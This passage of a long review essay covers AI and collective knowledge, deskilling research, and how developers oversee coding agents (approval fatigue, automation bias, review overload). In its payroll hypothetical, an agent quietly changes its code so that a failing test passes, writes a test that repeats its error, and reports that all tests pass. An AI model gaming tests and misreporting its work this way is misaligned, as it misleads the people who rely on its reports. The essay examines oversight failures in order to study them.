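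How much people reduce their effort depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that collapse becomes a self-sustaining trap only if this elasticity is above 4. At 4, a 10% fall in the reward would make people cut their effort by about a third.

The threshold comes from comparing the effort people supply with the effort needed to maintain knowledge when hardly any is left. Halving a very small stock of knowledge cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people would still supply half as much effort as before, so knowledge would eventually recover. With an elasticity of 6, they would supply only an eighth, and the stock would keep shrinking.

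Above the threshold, a community with enough knowledge can sustain it, while in one with too little, knowledge declines toward zero. More accurate AI raises the amount needed, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses in every community. Below the threshold, more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge but never causes this kind of collapse. In both cases, people are best off with moderately accurate AI, because each further improvement in advice helps them less while the loss of knowledge harms them more.

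### How likely is collapse?

Kallel and El Louadi's central objection is that no one knows the elasticity of effort, which they note probably varies a lot between fields. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, says that AI would erode but not eliminate knowledge in professions with mandatory training. Doctors, for example, have to study anatomy however good the diagnostic software is. The risk seems greater for knowledge that people pick up voluntarily, such as what a bakery owner learns about employment law.

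In the model, advice about a particular case is also worthless to anyone who lacks general knowledge. This may be true of a surgeon, but it is clearly too strong for the owner, who can pay a baker the right amount without knowing any law. The basic version also does not let AI add to general knowledge, although AI systems already discover new mathematical proofs that software can check. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow this, knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it unless AI can fully replace human learning.

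In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Older people who learned a subject before AI can teach it for decades, which would slow a collapse and give people time to notice it. People may also put the effort AI saves them into other problems. If an AI agent does a business's payroll, the owner may spend the time developing a sourdough recipe and publish it. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's central mechanism would fail if people systematically redirected their effort toward knowledge that others could use.

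Acemoglu and colleagues suggest preventing collapse with a temporary ban on agents' recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy, which the regulator in the model imposes by adding random error to the advice. Kallel and El Louadi call the remedy politically infeasible. It would also be hard to defend to the parent in the overdose case, who would get less accurate advice about the dose so that people in general would keep learning about medicine.

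The other remedy in the model is to pool what people learn more effectively, through forums, professional networks and open archives. Better pooling always makes people better off because it spreads knowledge and makes learning more worthwhile. But it may not keep up with AI. The AI accuracy that a community can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of its capacity to pool, so once that capacity is large, each tenfold increase adds roughly the same small amount.

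### Who will keep looking things up?

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) reaches a less drastic conclusion with a model in which AI systems learn from what people write. Le adapts Rogers' paradox, a result from research on cultural evolution. Copying takes less effort than learning firsthand, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of looking it up subtracts 0.3. People who look things up are always right, so they net 0.7. People who ask a chatbot spend almost no effort, so their average is about equal to its accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time, more people will ask it. They then repeat its answers in their own writing, including answers that have gone out of date, and the next chatbot is trained on that writing. Accuracy falls until it reaches 70%, when asking is no better than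 looking things up and everyone nets 0.7 on average, the same as they would without the chatbot.

Some people still have to look things up at that point. If 5% of facts change between one model and the next, about 12% of the new training text must come from people who do. If AI systems write 60% of the text, about 31% of people must look things up to keep the same fraction of the text fresh.

This pessimistic result depends on the assumption that looking things up is equally hard for everyone. When Le instead lets the difficulty vary from 0 to 0.6 across the population, people are better off on average with the chatbot (0.84 instead of 0.70), and the gains go to those who find learning hardest. So the owner who can't afford a lawyer may still benefit, even though the chatbot is less reliable than it would be if more people did their own research.

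Le tested part of the theory on small language models, each trained partly on the output of the one before it. The models had to name the city linked to each of 2,000 fictional people. In one condition, 40% of the cities changed between generations and 30% of the training text was new. Models that built on their predecessor's internal settings gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on new text. Real facts rarely change that fast. A chatbot that opens the current regulation before answering can also avoid the problem, as long as somebody keeps the regulation online.

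The outcome changes when answers are easy to check. In Le's model, if checking an answer takes an effort of 0.05 and people look it up themselves when it is wrong, their average rises to 0.93 and stays there. They also write down the corrected answer, which improves the next AI model. This seems a much better remedy than making AI less accurate. But Le assumes that a check always catches a wrong answer, and people's checks didn't always do so in Warren and colleagues' experiment. No one has yet tested Le's model with real users.

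### Dependence on a few providers

Individual users may also lose access because a company changes its product. An owner who asks the same chatbot the payroll question a year later and gets a different number can't tell whether the law has changed or the model has. A regulation has a date and usually a record of amendments, but a chatbot's answer may have neither. If the company has retired the old model, the owner can't ask it how it arrived at the first number.

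*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that when a few language models distribute most of the knowledge people use, private companies gain power over which subjects the public thinks about. Google already had some of this power when it only ranked links. It now also decides which searches get a written answer, and Xu and colleagues found that politically sensitive searches got one much less often. Caution on such topics may well be sensible, but Google doesn't publish its detailed criteria, and the researchers had to run tens of thousands of searches to see the pattern.

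Concentration may do harm even if the companies behave well. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models people who form beliefs partly from one another and partly from an AI system that learns from those beliefs. In the model, specialized systems that learn from a particular community or topic reliably improve what people believe. Replacing them with a single general system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. An assistant that a bakers' association runs to answer questions about local employment rules might therefore be worth keeping even if a general chatbot were better on average.

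### Making answers traceable and open to challenge

Many proposals would have AI systems record the provenance of their answers, meaning where the information came from and what happened to it on the way. Marchal and colleagues call for technical systems that do this, along with "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that such a system would have to let users verify that a source supports the specific claim, see how the system selected that source, and challenge or correct the answer.

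Google's summaries partly meet the first requirement, since they link to sources that support most of their claims. They do worse on the second, because nearly 30% of the sites they cite don't appear on the first page of results for the same search, and users can't see why the system selected them. A list of links doesn't help meet the third requirement.

Provenance is harder to establish when people repeat what AI has told them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses become narrower when it looks for sources and finds its own earlier answers. It gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writes an article around the list. A chatbot could later cite that article as a human source. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it. To be useful here, a provenance record would have to identify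 who found something out, as well as who wrote the article.

Such a record would also help with a complaint from Warren and colleagues' participants, who could read the evidence but didn't know who had written it. But it wouldn't pay the bookkeeper or the local newspaper for their work, or preserve users' corrections. If a baker tells a chatbot that it has overlooked an exemption, the correction may never leave that conversation, and the next baker to ask could get the same wrong answer. On a public forum, the correction would have appeared below the wrong answer.

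## Does using AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

A baker has to know that an exemption exists to correct a chatbot that has overlooked it. People often learn such things by doing the work themselves, and an owner who hands the payroll to an AI agent stops doing it. If supervising work takes skill and skill takes practice, then the more work people delegate to AI, the worse they will be at catching its mistakes.

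Each step of this argument can fail. An owner who checks two employees' pay by hand every month needs only arithmetic, which they are unlikely to lose. Reviewing an agent's work may itself be practice. A chatbot that explains the overtime rules may teach the owner more than years of filling in timesheets did.

### From control rooms to coding agents

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because a machine can control it better than the operator can, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is working and to take over when it isn't. Operators who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it, but the situations where they have to take over are often the most difficult. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills on manual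 ones, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, extends the worry to AI tools that help people judge whether claims are true.

Software engineers at Anthropic have described much the same problem. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with its coding agent, Claude Code. The company called the problem the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade when people rely on Claude too much.

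Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. In the transcripts, staff appeared to be stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the average number of messages a person sent per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

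The engineers disagreed about how much this mattered. One worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to write code. Another was sure their own skills were fading but thought they could recover them if needed. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have and only an experienced one would reject.

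These are impressions, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's ability to write or review code. The survey wasn't anonymous, all the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. The study is good evidence that skilled, heavy users take the problem seriously, but it can't show that their skills have declined.

### Losing a skill or never gaining it

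Suppose the bakery owner did the payroll by hand for ten years before handing it to an agent. A newly hired manager has only ever seen the agent's pay slips. Two years later, neither notices that the agent miscounts hours in holiday weeks. The owner has lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. The manager never acquired it because AI did the work that would have taught it. This is impaired skill formation.

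The engineer who expected to get their skills back was thinking of someone like the owner, who might need only a short refresher. The manager never learned the skills, and may also find it harder to notice the gap because they have never caught a payroll error and don't know what one looks like.

To detect deskilling, researchers have to test experienced people before and after a long period of using AI, preferably alongside similar people who don't use it. To detect impaired skill formation, they can teach beginners something new, with or without AI, and test them the same afternoon. The second kind of study is much cheaper, which probably explains why most of the experiments are about learning.

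### Experiments in which AI users learned less

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closest to testing the paradox of supervision. Its participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python at least once a week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

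The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The AI group's score was therefore about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as Anthropic wrote in its summary of the trial. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that these engineers learned by fixing them.

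*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found a similar contrast between the work students handed in and what they remembered of it. Bergh and Vassar gave 59 computer science undergraduates three short programming tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analyzed results for 55. ChatGPT users scored 89% on their code, and web search users scored 69%. On ten questions about the tasks, however, ChatGPT users scored 41% and web search users 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Since the gap hardly changed, the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with, rather than forgotten it faster.

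Some of those questions were about how the students' own code handled unusual cases. Anyone who can't remember that has to work it out again before judging whether the code is right. But the quiz tested memory, and students who did badly might still have found an error if they could have looked at the code.

The largest set of trials used much simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The chatbot group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

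Part of that gap was probably an artifact. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could solve three by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained and only 74% of the control group, which had therefore lost more of its weakest members. The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by basing exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions. The AI group later solved 76% of the test questions on their own, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%.

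Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have lost patience when the tool was removed, which would be a much smaller problem than failing to learn. A longer study makes it less likely that impatience fully explains the results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by André Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

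### Experiments in which AI users learned more

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those allowed to use it did. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students who had been allowed AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, about the gain they cite for structured human tutoring.

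A week later the students took another test, without warning, and the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also wrote better essays that week, this time without AI. Some students had broken the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group, but nobody did a week later. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how Contractor and Reyes identified them.

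AI can also help students learn over a whole course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Their scores, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

### Answers, hints and explanations

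Whether using AI weakens people's skills seems to depend a great deal on what they ask it to do. The best evidence is a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, summarized by Fan, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practiced with a standard version of GPT-4. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without it. Another group used a version instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their exam scores were not detectably lower.

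The versions were assigned at random, so Bastani's result can't be due to keener students choosing hints. Hints may still cause a loss too small for the study to detect, but the result shows that a developer can avoid much of the damage by changing the instructions to the same model.

Most other comparisons between ways of using AI are weaker evidence because people chose how to use it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two engineers who had AI write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86% on the quiz, while the four who just delegated averaged 39%. Even with much larger groups, the engineers who asked questions might have been more curious and done better without AI too. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains a week later and students who had it write for them did not, but those students also chose how to use it.

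The second experiment by Liu and colleagues happens to show how misleading such comparisons can be. They asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot:

| Main use of the chatbot | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, with no chatbot | – | 77% | 7% |

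People who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers, as one would expect if answers prevent learning. But people who had the chatbot and ignored it did best, beating the control group by 12 percentage points. Hardly anyone in either group had used AI, so AI use can't explain that gap. The people who ignored the chatbot were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though three easy problems at the beginning of the study had shown no difference between the groups. The same may be true of some who asked for hints.

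In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how much people used AI by varying the points they gave up for using it. The 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. In two of the three groups, people could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged, and the size of that fraction was set at random. The group that gave up less for each hint improved less than the group without AI, though the evidence for this is weak. In the final round, when neither group had AI, they were equally accurate, but the group that had been offered hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the other.

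Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. After accounting for this, they found no clear link between the number of requests and improvement. People chose how long to try on their own, so this isn't causal evidence either, but it fits Bastani's result. But working alone isn't always best. Fan describes a trial in which 329 students received AI feedback. Students were much less likely to revise their work when the feedback only prompted them to reflect than when it told them what to fix. A beginner may not know what to do with a question such as "How could you improve this?"

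The results also differ because AI can take over either the work that teaches a skill or work that competes with it for time. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, solving fraction problems was both the practice and the test, so people who copied answers lost the practice. Contractor and Reyes tested what students knew about a topic. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, which may have taught them more of the facts they needed. An owner who has AI format the pay slips gets more time to read the overtime rules, but one who has it classify every shift may never learn to apply them.

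### Doctors who use AI

Most of these experiments can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Spotting an adenoma unaided takes much the same skill as noticing that the AI has missed one, so doctors who lost that skill would also be worse at supervising the AI.

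Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had started using such a system. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the clinics introduced it (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

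But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The patients or the doctors' workload might have changed over the same months.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

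| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group's results changed significantly between the beginning and the end of the study. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Although the two studies counted different things, the experienced Norwegian doctors probably didn't lose as much skill as the Polish doctors, but they may have lost a little. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer after the AI was removed.

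Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their performance in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. AI may therefore cause a decline that disappears when people stop relying on it. That would be more reassuring to a doctor moving to a hospital without AI than to a hospital that uses it every day, where doctors need to notice what the AI misses.

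Two smaller pieces of evidence are also encouraging. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may naturally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily account for the result. The AI's marks could plausibly help people learn, since a trainee sees exactly where to look and can then judge whether the AI was right.

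### Pilots, programmers and other workers

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator on skills they seldom used. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as navigating and, as Trattner notes, recalling procedures. If AI has similar effects, a bakery owner who has used an agent for years might still find it easy to fill in a pay slip by hand but no longer remember which rules apply in a holiday week. A practice session that covered only filling in the slip would not reveal that the owner had forgotten the rules.

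For programmers, the longest records come from Codeforces, a website where people practice for programming contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study looked for the pattern it would tend to leave: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick fixes after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice fitted this pattern more closely gained less in the site's skill ratings. A fit one standard deviation closer went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain.

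The link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, among people who had also qualified for major contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, teams whose members had shifted further toward the pattern scored higher. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds let in people who used AI to practice more effectively and kept out people who used it to avoid practicing. That is reasonable, but a strong programmer also solves problems on the first attempt, with or without AI. The timing of the shift also didn't closely match the release of either ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

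Yao also summarizes two studies of AI at work. Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months and then set them a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who hadn't had the tool. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which suggests that some had learned from the AI and others had relied on it instead of learning. In Brynjolfsson's study of customer-support agents, people who had worked with AI could clearly still do the job without it. During outages, they handled chats faster than they had before they got it, though some of that improvement may have come from the experience they gained in the meantime.

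Results from schools are less encouraging. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online learning platform to compare mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on the AI-solvable problems than on the others in supervised tests. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on the AI-solvable problems rose by 85% relative to the others, probably because students were using AI. A teacher who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that the students were learning more.

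Trattner cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Those who started using AI got higher homework scores but lower scores on closed-book exams. Students who started early may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for. But the study lasted far longer than any of the experiments, and its results resemble Bastani's.

### What the studies leave out

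Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task themselves or remember facts about it. Few tested whether people could find mistakes in AI's work. The two abilities often go together, but an editor can spot a weak argument in an article they couldn't have written, and a programmer who can write a correct function may overlook a subtle error in someone else's.

Supervision depends on *verification capacity*, people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual checker, such as a test suite or an AI reviewer. The bakery manager might be able to notice a missing shift but not a misapplied holiday rule. Someone could therefore score well on a general test of payroll knowledge and still miss the error that matters. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions and the colonoscopy studies come closest to measuring verification capacity, but the debugging questions followed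 a single session with one library, and the colonoscopy studies did not test whether doctors noticed the AI's mistakes while using it.

There is also little evidence about how skills change over time. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what a person can do once the conversation is over. Fan gives the example of Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 conversations with students, nearly half of which were direct requests with little further engagement. A student who asks for a solution may be avoiding the work or checking an answer they have already found. Experiments can measure what people learned, but they usually involve no more than a thousand people and last a few hours or weeks. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population. That seems right, and nobody can yet say whether AI is improving them either.

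Longer studies also need a comparison group. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims more accurately with AI, but their unaided accuracy before using it didn't detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using AI fell from week to week. Since everyone in the study used AI, the decline might have come from boredom or harder questions.

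### How to test checking skill after AI use

Trattner proposes a protocol that could help to fill these gaps. Its subject is people who use AI to judge whether claims are true, and it works like this:

1. Everyone judges some claims without AI, to establish how good they are at the start.
2. Chance assigns them to one of four kinds of practice. Some see an AI verdict before they make up their own minds. Some see the evidence first and have to commit to a judgment before they see the verdict. Some practice without AI. The rest spend the time on something unrelated.
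3. The two AI groups judge new claims, with AI available for some and not for others, again at random.
4. One or two weeks later, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI. They may still be allowed to search the web, as long as the rule is the same for everybody.

The last step has to use new claims, because people might remember the right answers to ones they have already seen. The delay matters because an effect that vanishes overnight, like a brief loss of patience, isn't a change in skill.

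Trattner then calculates two quantities. The *epistemic transfer effect* is average accuracy on the delayed test after one kind of practice, minus average accuracy after another. The *tool-removal cost*, measured soon after practice, is average accuracy with AI minus average accuracy without it. Despite its name, it measures how much the tool adds at that moment, not what people have lost by using it, so it can be large even if people have learned a great deal.

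In Trattner's invented example, people who practiced with AI later judge 70% of claims correctly, the same as people who practiced without it. People who didn't practice get 60% right. AI adds 20 percentage points while it is available. The transfer effect is zero compared with practice without AI, and 10 points compared with no practice. Trattner calls the zero effect "verification on loan", since people judge better while they have the tool but end up no better than if they had practiced without it. They still learn something, because they do better than people who didn't practice.

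A study that finds no significant difference between the groups may just have been too small to detect one. Trattner therefore asks researchers to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and to call two groups equivalent only if the plausible range for the difference lies entirely within that limit. Researchers should also check who drops out, because if people who have become dependent on AI are less likely to return for a test without it, the remaining participants will make the group look more capable than it is.

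The protocol would need some changes to test how well people check an AI agent's work. Researchers could replace the claims with pay slips or short programs, some containing known kinds of errors. They would have to count false alarms as well as the errors people found, because someone who rejected every pay slip would catch every mistake. The agent would also have to make mistakes during practice, because people can't learn to notice errors by practicing with an AI that is always right. Testing for deskilling would take longer, because researchers would need to spend months following people who already had the skill, as Trattner recommends for tools used regularly at work.

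The right comparison also depends on what people would have done without AI. Researchers should compare AI use to practicing by hand if the bakery's new manager would otherwise have learned to do the payroll that way, but to no practice at all if the owner would otherwise have sent the timesheets to an outside bookkeeper. The same agent could leave the manager worse at spotting errors than they would have been without it, while leaving the owner better at spotting them.

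## Why do skilled supervisors still miss AI errors?

People can approve an error that they would easily recognize if someone pointed it out. Suppose an experienced programmer maintains payroll software for small businesses and knows the overtime rules well. In this example, bakers earn overtime for every hour they work beyond 40 in a week, and paid public holidays don't count as hours worked. The programmer asks an AI agent to fix how the software handles holiday weeks, and the agent's new code adds the eight hours of holiday pay to the hours worked. A baker who works 36 hours that week is credited with 44 and mistakenly gets four hours of overtime pay.

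If a colleague pointed to that line of code and asked whether it was right, the programmer would say no at once. But nobody asks, and the programmer approves the change.

### From instruction to approval

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the study can't show how common these habits are. But it helps explain how a capable person could miss the payroll error at each stage.

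The programmer doesn't mention in the instruction that paid holiday time doesn't count as work, because everyone in payroll knows that. Developers in the study similarly couldn't always tell in advance how much to spell out, and agents often missed things the developers found obvious.

The agent replies with a plan, and one step is to "include holidays in the weekly calculation". The programmer takes this to mean that the software will handle holidays properly, and accepts the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. A programmer who had already worked out the right total for a sample week might have asked what "include" meant.

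The agent then works for 20 minutes while the programmer answers email. It first keeps holiday hours separate, but an old test fails, so it merges the two totals without the programmer seeing. Most of the developers in the study never deliberately read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed it. They mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, so this may have done little harm. On a longer task, they could lose situation awareness, an understanding of what is going on in the system. The payroll programmer knows what they asked for and will soon see the result, but has missed the failed test, which was the best clue that something was wrong.

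During those 20 minutes, the agent also asks for permission 30 times, mostly to open files or run harmless commands. The programmer clicks "yes" every time, including when the agent asks to edit the function that adds up hours. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests.

Finally, the agent presents 400 changed lines in nine files and reports that all tests pass. The new test it wrote for holiday weeks expects a total of 44 hours, which repeats the mistake in the code.

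Reading those 400 lines would take a long time. The developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents' code was harder to understand than their own, and that they had to review everything again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. They relied on four shortcuts:

1. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.
2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
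3. They skimmed the code, summaries or reasoning for anything odd.
4. They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The first shortcut saves a lot of time because a plan is much shorter than the code. One developer said they looked at the plan and the result but didn't care what the agent did in between. The shortcut can fail if the agent departs from the plan, and another developer complained that agents sometimes "go on a tangent". It can also fail if the agent follows the plan exactly, as in the payroll case, where the programmer had misread it.

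One developer used an agent to build a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed. As with the two chatbots that agreed about payroll records, agreement is good evidence only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

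The payroll case shows both halves of automation bias. The programmer follows the agent's wrong answer and misses a problem that neither the agent nor its tests flagged. Developers in the study varied in how closely they checked agents' work. One read and approved every line of "serious" software, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Checking less closely is sensible when little depends on the work, but the payroll programmer does so with code that affects other people's wages.

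### Why a good record can mislead

A run of 100 good changes gives the programmer some reason to trust the agent, but less than it seems to. If one change in 50 contains a serious error, and errors fall at random, the chance of 100 clean changes in a row is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If the programmer notices only half of the errors, the chance of *seeing* none rises to about 37%. Careless checking therefore makes an agent look more reliable, which seems to justify less checking.

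Psychologists call this decline in attention "complacency." Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. They argue that serious failures may be too rare to correct the gap, so people may discover it only when something important goes wrong. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often such gaps occur.

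### More changes than people can read

The programmer's change then goes to a colleague who has a dozen other changes waiting for review. At many companies, developers submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that someone else can review before it is added to the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. AI's share of that growth is uncertain, but the paper estimates that AI multiplied output by at least about 1.5, and by as much as 2.09 if AI caused the whole increase.

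The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025:

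| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore commenting on more changes, but far more changes were also getting little or no human attention. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, so the middle row doesn't measure carelessness. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from 19% of pull requests to about 84% by the end.

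When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones were no less likely than human-written ones to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. This suggests that the main problem was the amount of work rather than too much trust in AI, which would presumably have led reviewers to scrutinize AI-written code less.

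Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether code written with AI gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations working on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

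*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, and projects approved them faster. The pattern was reversed for work done without AI. One would expect newcomers' work to need more checking, though the difference could arise if they used AI mainly for small, easy changes.

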